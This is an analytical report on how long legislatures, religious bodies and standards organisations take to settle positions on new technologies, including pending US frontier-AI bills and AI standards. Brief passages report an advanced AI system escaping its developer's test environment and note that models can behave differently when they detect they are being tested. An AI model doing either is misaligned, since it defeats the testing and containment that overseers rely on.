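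Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026 with four more sponsors from both parties. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Rep. Trahan's office said the bill overrides state law only on the catastrophic risks it covers, and leaves child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. That concession won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, but the three state laws deal largely with catastrophic risk. The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and in September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action.

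The Senate made less progress. In mid-September, its negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections.

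Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. AI bills were still in committee as members prepared for the new Congress, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires. Its sponsors can reintroduce it with the same text and coalition, but it has to go through the committee stage again.

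Democrats won both chambers in November and plan many AI bills. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes policy analyst Ed Mills, who thinks legislation is more likely than people expect because a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. He said Democrats could also try to attach AI rules to bills that must pass every year. The children's privacy and computer crime laws both became law that way.

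Members of Congress still disagree about how much power states should have to regulate AI. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would set minimum standards that states could exceed and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. They had not yet finished the bill's text (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

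Some senators also want a new committee. In a letter of the same date, Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026) complained that the Senate "is acting too slowly" and suggested a select committee on AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, answered with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers (Giella 2026). In 1945, the Senate had a special committee on atomic energy running within a month of Truman's message. An AI committee is still a proposal three and a half years after the Senate's first hearing on AI oversight.

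Seven other cases in the table took longer than the federal one has so far. Their median was 8.3 years, which, counting from May 2023, would put a federal statute in late 2031. Seven cases are too few for a forecast that exact, and unusually high public alarm about AI could speed up legislation. But planning on a federal statute in 2027 would be optimistic.

### How shocks speed things up

The SEC, the American stock market regulator, approved pauses in the trading of individual companies' shares five weeks after the crash of 6 May 2010. It moved this quickly by skipping most of the usual steps. It already had authority over the exchanges' rules, and the exchanges already ran trading halts that it could adapt. It used an accelerated procedure, on the grounds that another crash could come at any time, and approved the pauses only as a pilot until 10 December so that it could adjust them later.

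The changes that needed more than a new threshold took much longer. Regulators had struggled to reconstruct what happened on 6 May because no single record of orders across exchanges existed. The SEC proposed one that month and adopted the rule requiring it in July 2012, and brokers began reporting in June 2020. A shock gets officials to use the powers and designs they already have, and it may get a larger project started, but officials still have to design that project.

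In Congress, shocks have so far produced AI bills but no statute. A week after an incident involving Anthropic's Fable model, the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argued that the episode clearly showed the need for a law on the national security risks of the most advanced systems. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, one of its sponsors, Erin Houchin, noted that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. By mid-September, public alarm was strong enough that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their own bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The wider Senate talks stalled two weeks later. The SEC could act alone in 2010, but a statute needs both chambers and a president, and an alarm that persuades some of them may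 not persuade the others.

### What haste costs

The Atomic Energy Act put nuclear technology under civilian control, which was the right decision and has lasted. Its secrecy rules aged badly. They stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information with Britain, which had worked on the bomb under a secret wartime agreement unknown to Congress, and the British went on to build their own. The Act also kept nuclear materials under government ownership, so private companies could not own reactors. Congress rewrote the law in 1954 to allow commercial nuclear power and more sharing with allies.

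Britain passed its fastest law in this field to close a gap that may not have existed. The 1990 Act defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the Act. Nineteen days later, Parliament made it a crime to place one in a woman's womb. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling within weeks, and in 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed that the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos all along. The emergency law did no obvious harm, and Parliament replaced it in 2008.

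Laws that take a long time to pass can still have gaps and ambiguities. The ambiguous definition came out of eight years' work. Congress took nearly thirteen years to ban genetic discrimination, and the ban covered health insurance and employment but not life, disability or long-term care insurance. A bill does not improve while it waits for a floor vote. The six years Britain took to legislate after the Warnock report were different, because the public debate over embryo research continued and people changed their minds.

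A more specific danger is that people use a crisis to promote what they already sell. Clarke and Cooke's *The 'Old AI'* (2022) gives an example from New York in the late 1880s. After overhead electric wires killed people there, Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, called for a ban on alternating current, which his competitors sold. Burying high-voltage lines of both kinds was the better remedy, but Edison argued against it. Gas companies joined in, although gas lamps caused more fires and deaths than electric ones.

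Clarke and Cooke, who are not historians, warn that their account may well contain an important error, and they seem to overstate how new the rules were. New York State had ordered companies to bury their wires in 1884, but the companies had resisted. After a lineman died in front of a lunchtime crowd in October 1889, the city began cutting the wires down, and for a time most of its electric supply was off. The death led the city to enforce an existing law, which may be why Edison's proposal got nowhere.

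Something similar could happen with AI, where companies, states and safety groups all have drafts ready. The Institute for Law & AI called the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan the best federal attempt so far, but thought Congress should not pass it as it stood because it overrode too much state law and gave federal officials too little power. A crisis that summer could have led Congress to pass it unchanged.

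Legislators who act in a hurry can limit the damage from their mistakes by making the law temporary. The SEC's pauses covered only part of the market, so a stock could stop trading while funds that held it kept trading. Because the pauses were a pilot, the SEC could widen them, and from 2013 it replaced them with price bands that prevent trades at extreme prices. The bands also needed more work, because on 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 halts, mostly in exchange-traded funds. The 1946 Act had no expiry date, and its mistakes stayed in force for eight years.

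## How long do churches and other religious bodies take?

A church's response time depends heavily on which kind of statement counts as its settled position. A bill becomes law on the day a president or monarch signs it, but a church may have no equivalent date, because its leaders teach at several levels of authority. A pope, for example, may speak about a technology decades before the Vatican publishes a ruling on it.

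### Grades of authority

In the Catholic Church, a study document from a Vatican academy is not binding. A speech by the pope carries more weight, but popes give hundreds of them. An instruction comes from the Vatican's doctrinal office, the Congregation (since 2022 the Dicastery) for the Doctrine of the Faith, and the pope approves it before publication. An encyclical is a teaching letter from the pope, and usually the most authoritative text he writes on a moral question. Only the constitutions of a general council and infallible definitions rank higher, and no pope has issued an infallible definition since 1950.

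Church bodies that decide by vote also issue documents with different levels of authority. The Lambeth Conference brings together the bishops of the Anglican Communion, the worldwide family of churches that grew out of the Church of England. Its committees write long reports, but according to the Lambeth Conference's *The Lambeth 1930* (1930), the Conference affirmed its resolutions and "these alone". The Embryo Project Encyclopedia notes that even the resolutions do not bind the member churches, which make their own rules, though many Anglican leaders use the resolutions as a guide.

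The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, also votes on resolutions. Richard Land, who led its ethics commission from 1988 to 2013, explained in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that the resolutions do not bind any Baptist or Baptist organisation, but are a serious sign of what members agree on at the time.

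In the table, first attention means a speech or a committee's first session, and a settled position means an instruction, encyclical, council text or assembly resolution. First use means the first IVF birth, the American approval of the pill or the bombing of Hiroshima.

| Body and subject | First official act | Settled position | Years between | Years since first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic, contraceptive pill | Papal speech, September 1958 | Encyclical, July 1968 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
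| Catholic, IVF | Papal speech, May 1956 | Instruction, February 1987 | 30.8 | 8.6 |
| Catholic, nuclear attacks on cities | Papal speech, February 1943 | Council text, December 1965 | 22.8 | 20.3 |
| Catholic, AI | Rome Call, February 2020 | Encyclical, May 2026 | 6.2 | |
| Anglican, contraception | Resolution against, August 1908 | Resolution allowing, August 1930 | 22.0 | |
| Southern Baptist, IVF | | Resolution, June 2024 | | 45.9 |
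| Southern Baptist, AI | Leaders' statement, April 2019 | Resolution, June 2023 | 4.2 | |
| International Islamic Fiqh Academy, IVF | Session, December 1985 | Resolution, October 1986 | 0.8 | 8.2 |

The median of the seven response times is 9.9 years, compared with a little over six for the legislatures. This figure is weak because the cases are mostly famous ones and the times range from ten months to thirty-one years. The Catholic times are long partly because popes spoke early. Pius XII rejected fertilisation outside the body twenty-two years before the first child conceived that way was born.

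### The contraceptive pill

Pius XII also took a position on the pill before it was sold as a contraceptive. In September 1958 he told a congress of blood specialists that women could take ovulation-suppressing pills as medical treatment, but not to avoid pregnancy. American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in May 1960. Some Catholics thought it might differ morally from older methods because it left the sexual act unchanged. *The Impact of Humanae Vitae* reports that in 1963 the Dutch bishops hoped the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's bishops then meeting in Rome, would take up the question.

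The Council left the question of contraception to a commission, which John XXIII had set up in March 1963 with six members. His successor, Paul VI, expanded it to about seventy, including married couples. In 1966 most of them concluded that the Church should relax its rule. Two years later, Paul VI (1968) kept the rule in *Humanae Vitae*. He wrote that he had not accepted the commission's conclusions because its members had not fully agreed and some of their criteria departed from the Church's constant teaching on marriage.

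Wooden (2018) reported that documents in the Vatican archives, to which Pope Francis had given a scholar special access, disproved the "myth" that Paul VI largely wrote the encyclical by himself. Paul VI also asked many bishops for their views. The drafting and consultation took time, but the hardest part was that most of his advisers wanted a conclusion he thought he had no power to reach. He wrote in the encyclical that the Church, as guardian and interpreter of the moral law, could never declare lawful what was in fact unlawful.

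The commission weakened the rule it was studying. Catholic moral theologians had long debated whether a person may act against a law whose validity is in serious doubt, and many thought a person could. The existence of a papal commission suggested that this law was in doubt. Paul VI had announced in June 1964 that the old teaching still held in the meantime, but *The Impact of Humanae Vitae* describes the spread of the view that couples could ignore it in good conscience. A study group is usually an easy first step, but when a church claims its teaching does not change, opening an inquiry can look like admitting that it might.

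Paul VI wrote that perhaps not everyone would easily accept the teaching. EBSCO's *Pope Paul VI Issues Encyclical on Birth Control* (2023) records that many Catholics disregarded it. In American surveys, about half of married Catholic women were using forbidden methods in 1965, and about two-thirds in 1970. The encyclical neither started nor stopped that rise.

### IVF and the value of an existing principle

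The Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith ruled on IVF in its *Instruction on Respect for Human Life in Its Origin*, better known as *Donum Vitae*. The ruling is dated 22 February 1987, eight and a half years after Louise Brown's birth, whereas the British Parliament took more than twelve. Bishops, theologians, doctors and scientists had written to Rome with questions, and the Congregation consulted widely and studied earlier declarations by bishops in different countries.

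The Congregation rejected IVF even for a married couple using their own eggs and sperm, and even if no embryo died. Its argument came from *Humanae Vitae*, in which Paul VI taught that people may not separate the two meanings of the sexual act, the union of the couple and the creation of children. Contraception allows sex without procreation, and the Congregation reasoned that IVF makes an analogous separation by allowing procreation without sex. It supported this with papal speeches from 1949 to 1958, most of them about artificial insemination.

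The need for continuity, which had made the decision on the pill so difficult, made the one on IVF easier because the Congregation could extend a principle instead of finding one. But relying on earlier rulings also makes errors more damaging, because a Catholic who thinks Paul VI was wrong in 1968 has reason to doubt the 1987 ruling as well.

A settled position also goes out of date. In 1992 doctors reported the first births from injecting a single sperm into an egg, a technique that *Donum Vitae* could not have covered by name. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith updated that document after twenty years with *Dignitas Personae* (2008), which rejected the technique and dealt with embryo freezing and cloning. The principle had lasted, but in the sixteen years after those births couples and doctors had to apply it to new methods themselves.

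### Nuclear weapons

The Church's position on nuclear weapons has developed in stages, because the bomb raised several moral questions. In February 1943, more than two years before Hiroshima, Pius XII warned the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that atomic energy could cause a catastrophe. John XXIII called for a ban on nuclear weapons in the encyclical *Pacem in Terris* in April 1963. In December 1965 the Second Vatican Council condemned any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying whole cities. The table gives the date of that condemnation.

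The Council did not settle whether a state may own nuclear weapons to deter others. In 1982 John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence could still be morally acceptable under the conditions of the time, as a step towards disarmament. In November 2017, seventy-two years after Hiroshima, Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as the threat to use them. John Paul's judgement had depended on progress towards disarmament, so Francis could go further without saying that John Paul had been wrong.

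The Church therefore took eighteen, twenty or seventy-two years to respond to the bomb, depending on what counts as a response. The bishops could answer the old moral question about killing civilians with existing teaching on war. Popes had much less teaching to draw on for deterrence, in which a country makes a threat it hopes never to carry out.

### Bodies that decide by assembly

Anglican bishops took 22 years and three meetings to go from condemning contraception to allowing it in some cases. In 1908 they called artificial methods "demoralising to character and hostile to national welfare", according to the Anglican Communion Office's *Resolutions Archive from 1908*. In 1920 they gave an "emphatic warning" against "unnatural means", but declined to lay down rules for every abnormal case. In 1930 they voted 193 to 67 to allow other methods for couples who had a moral obligation to limit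 their families and a sound reason not to abstain completely, according to the Office's *Resolutions Archive from 1930* (2005). They still condemned contraception motivated by "selfishness, luxury, or mere convenience".

At the 1920 Lambeth Conference, the bishops put off a decision about contraception for ten years. On 6 August the Bishop of London presented a compromise text, which he said reflected an agreement reached after consulting everybody. Henson (1920), an English bishop, wrote in his diary entry *Fri 6 August 1920* that he stood up at once to say that nobody had consulted him. He argued that no one doubted contraception was legitimate in abnormal cases, and that the Conference was refusing to face the question of normal ones. The compromise passed, and the bishops' next chance to answer that question came in 1930.

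Opponents of the reversal included Charles Gore, a former Bishop of Oxford, who called it "a disastrous abandonment" of the 1920 position in a pamphlet republished by Project Canterbury (1930). But he could not stop it by appealing to continuity, because one Lambeth Conference does not bind the next.

Southern Baptists can reverse their positions even faster. In 1971 their annual meeting supported laws that would allow abortion in a range of cases, including damage to the mother's emotional health. By 1980 it opposed abortion except to save the mother's life. Messengers, the voting attendees, can amend or delete each proposed resolution (Wingfield, 2026, *SBC Resolutions Committee wades into hot topics*). In 2026 the resolutions committee published its proposals on 1 June, eight days before the meeting opened, which left little time for consultation.

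Southern Baptists vote on resolutions every year, but they passed their first one devoted to IVF in June 2024, almost 46 years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby. Four months earlier, the Alabama Supreme Court had ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful-death law, and clinics there had paused treatment. The resolution urged couples to use only treatments consistent with the dignity of the embryo, but did not reject all forms of IVF. Many Baptists had used IVF or knew families who had, and nothing forced the convention to address it until the court case.

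### What a missed meeting costs

If a question comes up at a random time between regular meetings, the wait for the next meeting is on average half the interval between them. If that meeting postpones the question or appoints a committee to report back to the next one, the wait grows by a full interval. The average total is then a year and a half for a body that meets annually, and about fifteen years for the Lambeth Conference, which meets about every ten years.

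Conferences can also be delayed. The Second World War prevented the Lambeth Conference due in 1940, and the bishops next met in 1948, eighteen years after the vote on contraception. Their resolutions on marriage that year dealt mostly with divorce and remarriage, and they returned to family planning in 1958. The Archbishop of Canterbury did not call a conference in 2018 because the member churches were deeply divided, and the pandemic then delayed the one planned for 2020 until 2022, fourteen years after the previous conference.

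The same pandemic caused Southern Baptists to miss one annual meeting. The Southern Baptist Convention's *2026 SBC Daily Bulletin* (2026) lists the 2026 gathering as the 168th annual meeting in the denomination's 181st year. The early conventions met every two or three years, and since 1866 the Convention has missed only three meetings, two in wartime and one in 2020.

If the next Lambeth Conference meets in 2032 and postpones a question about advanced AI, the following one would be in about 2042. Toby Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world is 2038, between the two conferences. Anglicans have smaller bodies that meet more often, but none of them can speak for all the bishops.

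Bodies without a fixed meeting schedule can wait even longer. Orthodox churches agreed in 1961 to prepare a council of the whole Orthodox world. It met in Crete in 2016, and four of the fourteen churches stayed away, including the Russian church, the largest.

### An Islamic council and a Jewish committee

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy brings together jurists from the member states of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation to rule on Islamic law. It discussed IVF at its second session, in December 1985, and postponed the decision for further study. At the next session, ten months later in October 1986, the jurists listed seven procedures and forbade the five that involved a donor or a surrogate. They allowed a married couple to use their own egg and sperm for IVF or insemination.

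Egypt's Grand Mufti, the state's chief legal scholar, had already given much the same answer in a fatwa of March 1980, twenty months after Louise Brown's birth. One scholar can issue a fatwa without waiting for a meeting, but other scholars are free to disagree. The Academy's ruling took six years longer but had broader agreement.

Conservative Judaism, a mostly American movement, has a Committee on Jewish Law and Standards that works faster by requiring less agreement. An opinion becomes a valid option if six of the committee's twenty-five voting members support it. Two contradictory opinions can both qualify, and the local rabbi then chooses between them. A body that needs one answer for everyone has to wait until most of its members agree or someone overrules them. In June 2019, eight months before the Vatican's first major initiative on AI, the committee approved an opinion by Rabbi Daniel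 Nevins on artificial intelligence and autonomous machines. The opinion covered who is responsible for a machine's actions, whether a machine can fulfil a religious duty, and autonomous weapons.

### The Catholic Church and AI

The Vatican reached an encyclical on AI six years after its academy's first declaration, through progressively weightier texts.

| Date | Text | Grade | Years since the Rome Call |
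|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Rome Call for AI Ethics | Voluntary pledge | 0 |
| December 2023 | Francis, message for the World Day of Peace | Papal message | 3.8 |
| June 2024 | Francis, address to the G7 leaders | Speech | 4.3 |
| January 2025 | *Antiqua et Nova* | Note by two Vatican departments, approved by the pope | 4.9 |
| May 2026 | Leo XIV, *Magnifica Humanitas* | Encyclical | 6.2 |

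The Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and the Italian government. Its signatories pledged to follow six principles, including transparency and reliability. The call set no doctrine and included no way to enforce the pledges.

Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI was bringing another. Leo XIII's encyclical on labour, *Rerum Novarum*, dates from 1891, more than a century after factories began to use steam engines. Leo XIV signed his own encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, attended its presentation on 25 May.

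The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compared the encyclical with what Francis had done for climate change. John Paul II mentioned the greenhouse effect in a message for January 1990, and Francis's encyclical on the environment followed 25 years later, in 2015. AI moved from a minor text to a major one in about a quarter of that time.

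No Catholic text on AI outranked the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* as of early December 2026, and Catholic bishops and theologians will have to reckon with it for as long as the Church teaches about AI. Plotz (2026), in *How I Learned to Fear AI*, understates its rank by saying that it lacks the force of a papal bull and makes no claim to infallibility. A bull is only a format for papal letters, with a lead seal, and the encyclical *Humanae Vitae* made no claim to infallibility either.

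Southern Baptists moved sooner, but with less authority. In 2019 their ethics commission published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which had more than 70 signatories and which the commission calls the first faith-based statement on AI ethics. The Jewish opinion followed two months later. The Southern Baptists' 2023 meeting then adopted a resolution calling for "the utmost care and discernment". The Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* described it as probably the first such statement by a major denomination. The Baptist Paper reports that another text, the Brentwood Statement, appeared before the 2026 meeting and that its supporters hope to influence local churches.

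### Present uses or transformative AI?

Most of this teaching concerns AI that people already use. The Rome Call sets out how companies should design and run their systems. *Antiqua et Nova* covers work, schooling, medicine, misinformation and war at length. It mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence early on, but mainly to report that some people hope for them and others fear them. It discusses threats to humanity's survival mostly in connection with weapons.

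The Baptist leaders of 2019 were more direct, affirming that AI would come to far surpass many human abilities but denying that it would ever have the same worth or dignity as a human being. The claim about worth doesn't depend on forecasts, so a church can settle it decades early. Nevins likewise excluded machines from religious duties because of what they are, regardless of what they can do.

Rules about conduct are less durable. A bishop can tell a hospital to keep a doctor responsible for each decision, which makes sense while the doctor can check the machine's reasoning. The advice is little help if the machine is far better than the doctor and nobody can follow its reasoning, or if most paid work has disappeared. The update to *Donum Vitae* suggests that churches would then keep their principles but need years to work out how to apply them.

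### What moral authority can change

Churches have the most control over their own institutions. Catholic hospitals generally do not offer IVF, and *Donum Vitae* urged the people who run them to observe its rules. Vatican City issued AI guidelines for its own offices that took effect in January 2025. Churches with schools, hospitals and investments could issue similar guidelines for them without waiting for doctrine on superintelligence.

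Influence on legislators is harder to measure. The Congregation wrote in 1987 that researchers could not be left to regulate themselves, and asked governments to ban embryo experiments, donor eggs and sperm, and surrogacy. In 2004 Italy passed a law that banned donor eggs and sperm and embryo research but allowed IVF for couples. When opponents forced a referendum in 2005, the bishops urged Catholics to stay at home, and turnout was about 26 per cent, far below the half needed for a valid result. The bishops probably helped keep turnout low, but no Italian referendum had reached that threshold since 1995. The constitutional court later struck down much of the law.

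When a religious authority rules may matter as much as its rank. *Humanae Vitae* came when about half of married American Catholic women already used contraceptive methods the Church forbade, and it changed little. Egypt's first IVF clinic opened in 1986, six years after the Grand Mufti's fatwa allowed IVF but banned the use of donors, and clinics in most Sunni countries still refuse to use them. But Sunni authorities had an easier task, since they allowed couples most of what they wanted, and governments and medical associations in many of those countries adopted the ban.

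## How long do standards bodies take?

A standard is a technical document that lets different people build or test things in the same way. It might specify the dimensions of a shipping container or how a browser encrypts a password. Most standards are voluntary, and companies follow them because customers, insurers or regulators expect it. A standards body can therefore agree on one without a parliamentary majority. In the six cases below, the median time from first attention to publication was about five years, compared with a little over six for the legislatures.

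| Standard | First attention | Formal call, request or project | Published | Years from first attention | Years from formal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption (NIST) | Announcement, January 1997 | September 1997 | November 2001 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Web encryption, TLS 1.3 (IETF) | First draft, April 2014 | April 2014 | August 2018 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Post-quantum encryption (NIST) | Workshop, April 2015 | December 2016 | August 2024 | 9.4 | 7.7 |
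| AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001 | Committee, October 2017 | 2020 | December 2023 | 6.2 | 3 to 4 |
| AI Risk Management Framework (NIST) | Act of Congress, January 2021 | July 2021 | January 2023 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| AI quality management, EN 18286 (CEN-CENELEC) | Committee, 2021 | May 2023 | July 2026 | about 5 | 3.1 |

The table covers six projects that all finished and leaves out the ones that stalled. If we count from the formal start instead, the median is just under four years.

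### How ISO and the IEC make a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national bodies, such as Britain's BSI. A country that wants a say in a subject joins the committee for it as a participating member, which obliges it to vote.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start, and several countries must promise experts | 12 weeks |
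| Preparatory | A working group writes the draft | Varies |
| Committee | Participating members comment on the draft (optional) | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry | All national bodies comment and vote | 3 months |
| Approval | National bodies vote yes or no on the final text, unless the enquiry led to no technical changes | 8 weeks |
| Publication | ISO's central office edits and issues the text | Some weeks |

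According to ISO, a draft passes the enquiry stage if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. A draft that fails goes back to the committee.

Official durations count only from when members approve the project, so they leave out earlier studies and the proposal vote. The committee then chooses a track. ISO's guide for delegates (2020) allowed 18 months to publication on the fastest track, with the enquiry draft due after 8 months. The 24-month and 36-month tracks allowed 12 and 24 months for that draft. Even the fastest track leaves ten months for voting, translation and editing after the experts have a complete text. A committee that misses its deadlines risks losing the project, but it can register the same work again and restart the count, which makes the official duration shorter than the time the work actually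 took.

ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Its targets have tightened somewhat since 2003, when it introduced tracks of two, three and four years.

European standards that support a law take longer. The European Commission requests them, and two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write most of them. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the text again after publication. If the text matches the law, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Courts and regulators then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal duties it covers.

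At a European Parliament hearing in March 2026, speakers said such a standard takes eight years on average. CEN and CENELEC disputed this in *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026), citing a Commission evaluation that found 6.1 years. Their *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity* gives 1.7 years for the Commission to prepare its request, 3.1 years for drafting a standard from scratch or 4.4 years for drafting one based on ISO or IEC texts, and 1.2 years for submission and listing. CEN and CENELEC conclude that they account for only about half the time, but drafting takes about 60 per cent of it for standards based on ISO or IEC texts.

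### The internet engineers and the open competition

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules, has no formal members and takes no votes. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and propose a draft. The chair decides when the group has reached "rough consensus", meaning it has dealt with every serious objection, even if some people still disagree. The whole IETF then usually has two weeks to comment before a steering group reviews the text.

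IETF engineers also like to test a draft in working software before they finish it. While they were writing TLS 1.3, which protects most web traffic, browser makers tried out the drafts and found that some firewalls cut off the new connections. The group therefore changed the protocol to look like its predecessor. TLS 1.3 went through 28 drafts in just over four years. Although the IETF does without votes, its median time from first draft to publication rose from a little over a year in 2001 to more than three years in 2020.

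The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used open competitions to choose encryption standards. In January 1997 it announced that it would replace the Data Encryption Standard, a 1970s cipher whose keys were by then short enough for a machine to guess. Fifteen designs qualified. Their inventors and many outside cryptographers spent two years trying to break them, and in October 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design. It published the design as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001.

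NIST's competition for post-quantum cryptography was much slower. A large quantum computer could break the methods that protect most online communication, but nobody knew when one would exist. In an April 2016 report, NIST argued for starting without knowing the date, because deploying the current methods had taken almost twenty years. It called for submissions that December, received 82, and published the first three standards in August 2024.

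The extra years probably prevented a serious mistake. In February 2022, a cryptographer showed how to break Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That July, two other researchers broke another surviving candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. By then, both designs had been under public scrutiny for more than four years. If NIST had chosen in 2020, it might have standardised one of them.

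Organisations must then replace the old methods. The mathematician Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is that an organisation is already late if the years it needs to migrate, plus the years its data must stay secret, exceed the years until a quantum computer can break those methods. The secrecy period counts because attackers can store encrypted messages now and read them later. NIST's draft schedule of November 2024 would discourage the most common vulnerable methods after 2030 and forbid them for federal use after 2035, twenty years after NIST's first workshop. In March 2026 Google set itself a deadline of 2029, citing faster progress in quantum computing, and the internet company Cloudflare set the same deadline in April.

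### Standards for AI

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the quickest of the six, came out in January 2023, two years after Congress ordered it. NIST consulted widely and issued two drafts, but it did not need anyone's vote. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations on identifying, measuring and managing the risks of their AI systems, and it does not set acceptable levels for those risks.

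ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, goes further by setting requirements that an auditor can check. They cover how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it and how the organisation assesses risks, rather than how well a model performs. The requirements don't depend on a particular technology, so the arrival of ChatGPT late in the drafting did not make them obsolete.

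The European standards for the AI Act have been harder to produce. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025. That left 23 months for work that takes the two bodies just over three years on average. JTC 21 missed the deadline and then a later one of August 2025.

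In October 2025 the bodies' technical boards took what they called exceptional measures (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A draft that passed its public enquiry would skip the final vote, and the committee would address any remaining comments in the next edition.

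The first result was EN 18286, on quality management, which the bodies adopted on 12 July 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when it was listed in the Official Journal. Drafting took 3.1 years from the Commission's request, the same as the European average, but listing took three months, compared with the usual 1.2 years. EN 18286 covers only one of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come, and EU legislators had already postponed the high-risk duties partly for that reason.

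### Why it takes so long

ISO's rules define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on important points from any major interest. A group must therefore work through objections that a parliament could outvote, and larger groups have more of them. JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse European committees in memory, according to a newsletter by Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards. He also lists other European standards that came late, including a revision of the cement standard that had gone on for more than a decade.

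Most of the experts are volunteers, paid by their employers rather than the standards body. They write drafts between other duties, and the same few people often work on several projects. Universities, charities and small firms find it hardest to spare anyone for years of meetings.

Legal review also adds time. CEN and CENELEC take about 2.6 years to draft a European standard that does not support a law, and half a year longer to draft one that does. For standards based on ISO or IEC texts, the gap is 1.8 years. The two bodies attribute the gaps to the Commission's checks. That is plausible for the larger gap, since an international text rarely matches European law without changes. But standards that determine who may sell a product also attract more disputes, so some of the difference would remain without the checks.

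AI standards have a further problem, because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure much of what they cover. Laboratories agree on how to test the strength of concrete, and cryptographers agree on what counts as breaking a cipher, which made NIST's competitions possible. But a language model's score can change with the wording of a question, or rise because the test questions were in its training data, and a model can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Smith points out that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. If a committee takes three years to agree on an AI test, the models it had in mind may also be long out of use by then.

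Companies have money at stake in the wording of a standard, which can raise a rival's costs or make a firm's existing practice the official one. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up a case about the committee's transparency and its mix of experts. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to ensure more openness from the organisations writing the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness would make it easier to see whose interests shaped a text, though it might slow the drafting.

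### Faster routes and what they give up

ISO and the IEC publish several kinds of document that need less agreement than a full standard.

| Document | Who approves it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specification | Two-thirds of the committee's voting members | The enquiry among all national bodies |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | A simple majority of the committee's voting members | The same enquiry, and permanence, since it lapses after six years at most |
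| Technical report | A simple majority of the committee's voting members | Any requirements, since it only informs |
| International workshop agreement | The participants in an open workshop | National votes, and permanence, with the same six-year limit |

A workshop agreement can be ready in under a year. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, as a publicly available specification (PAS). This gave carmakers a document to work from while the subject was still changing. The committee must confirm, replace or withdraw the specification by a set date, which is an advantage for an institution that expects to learn a lot in the next few years.

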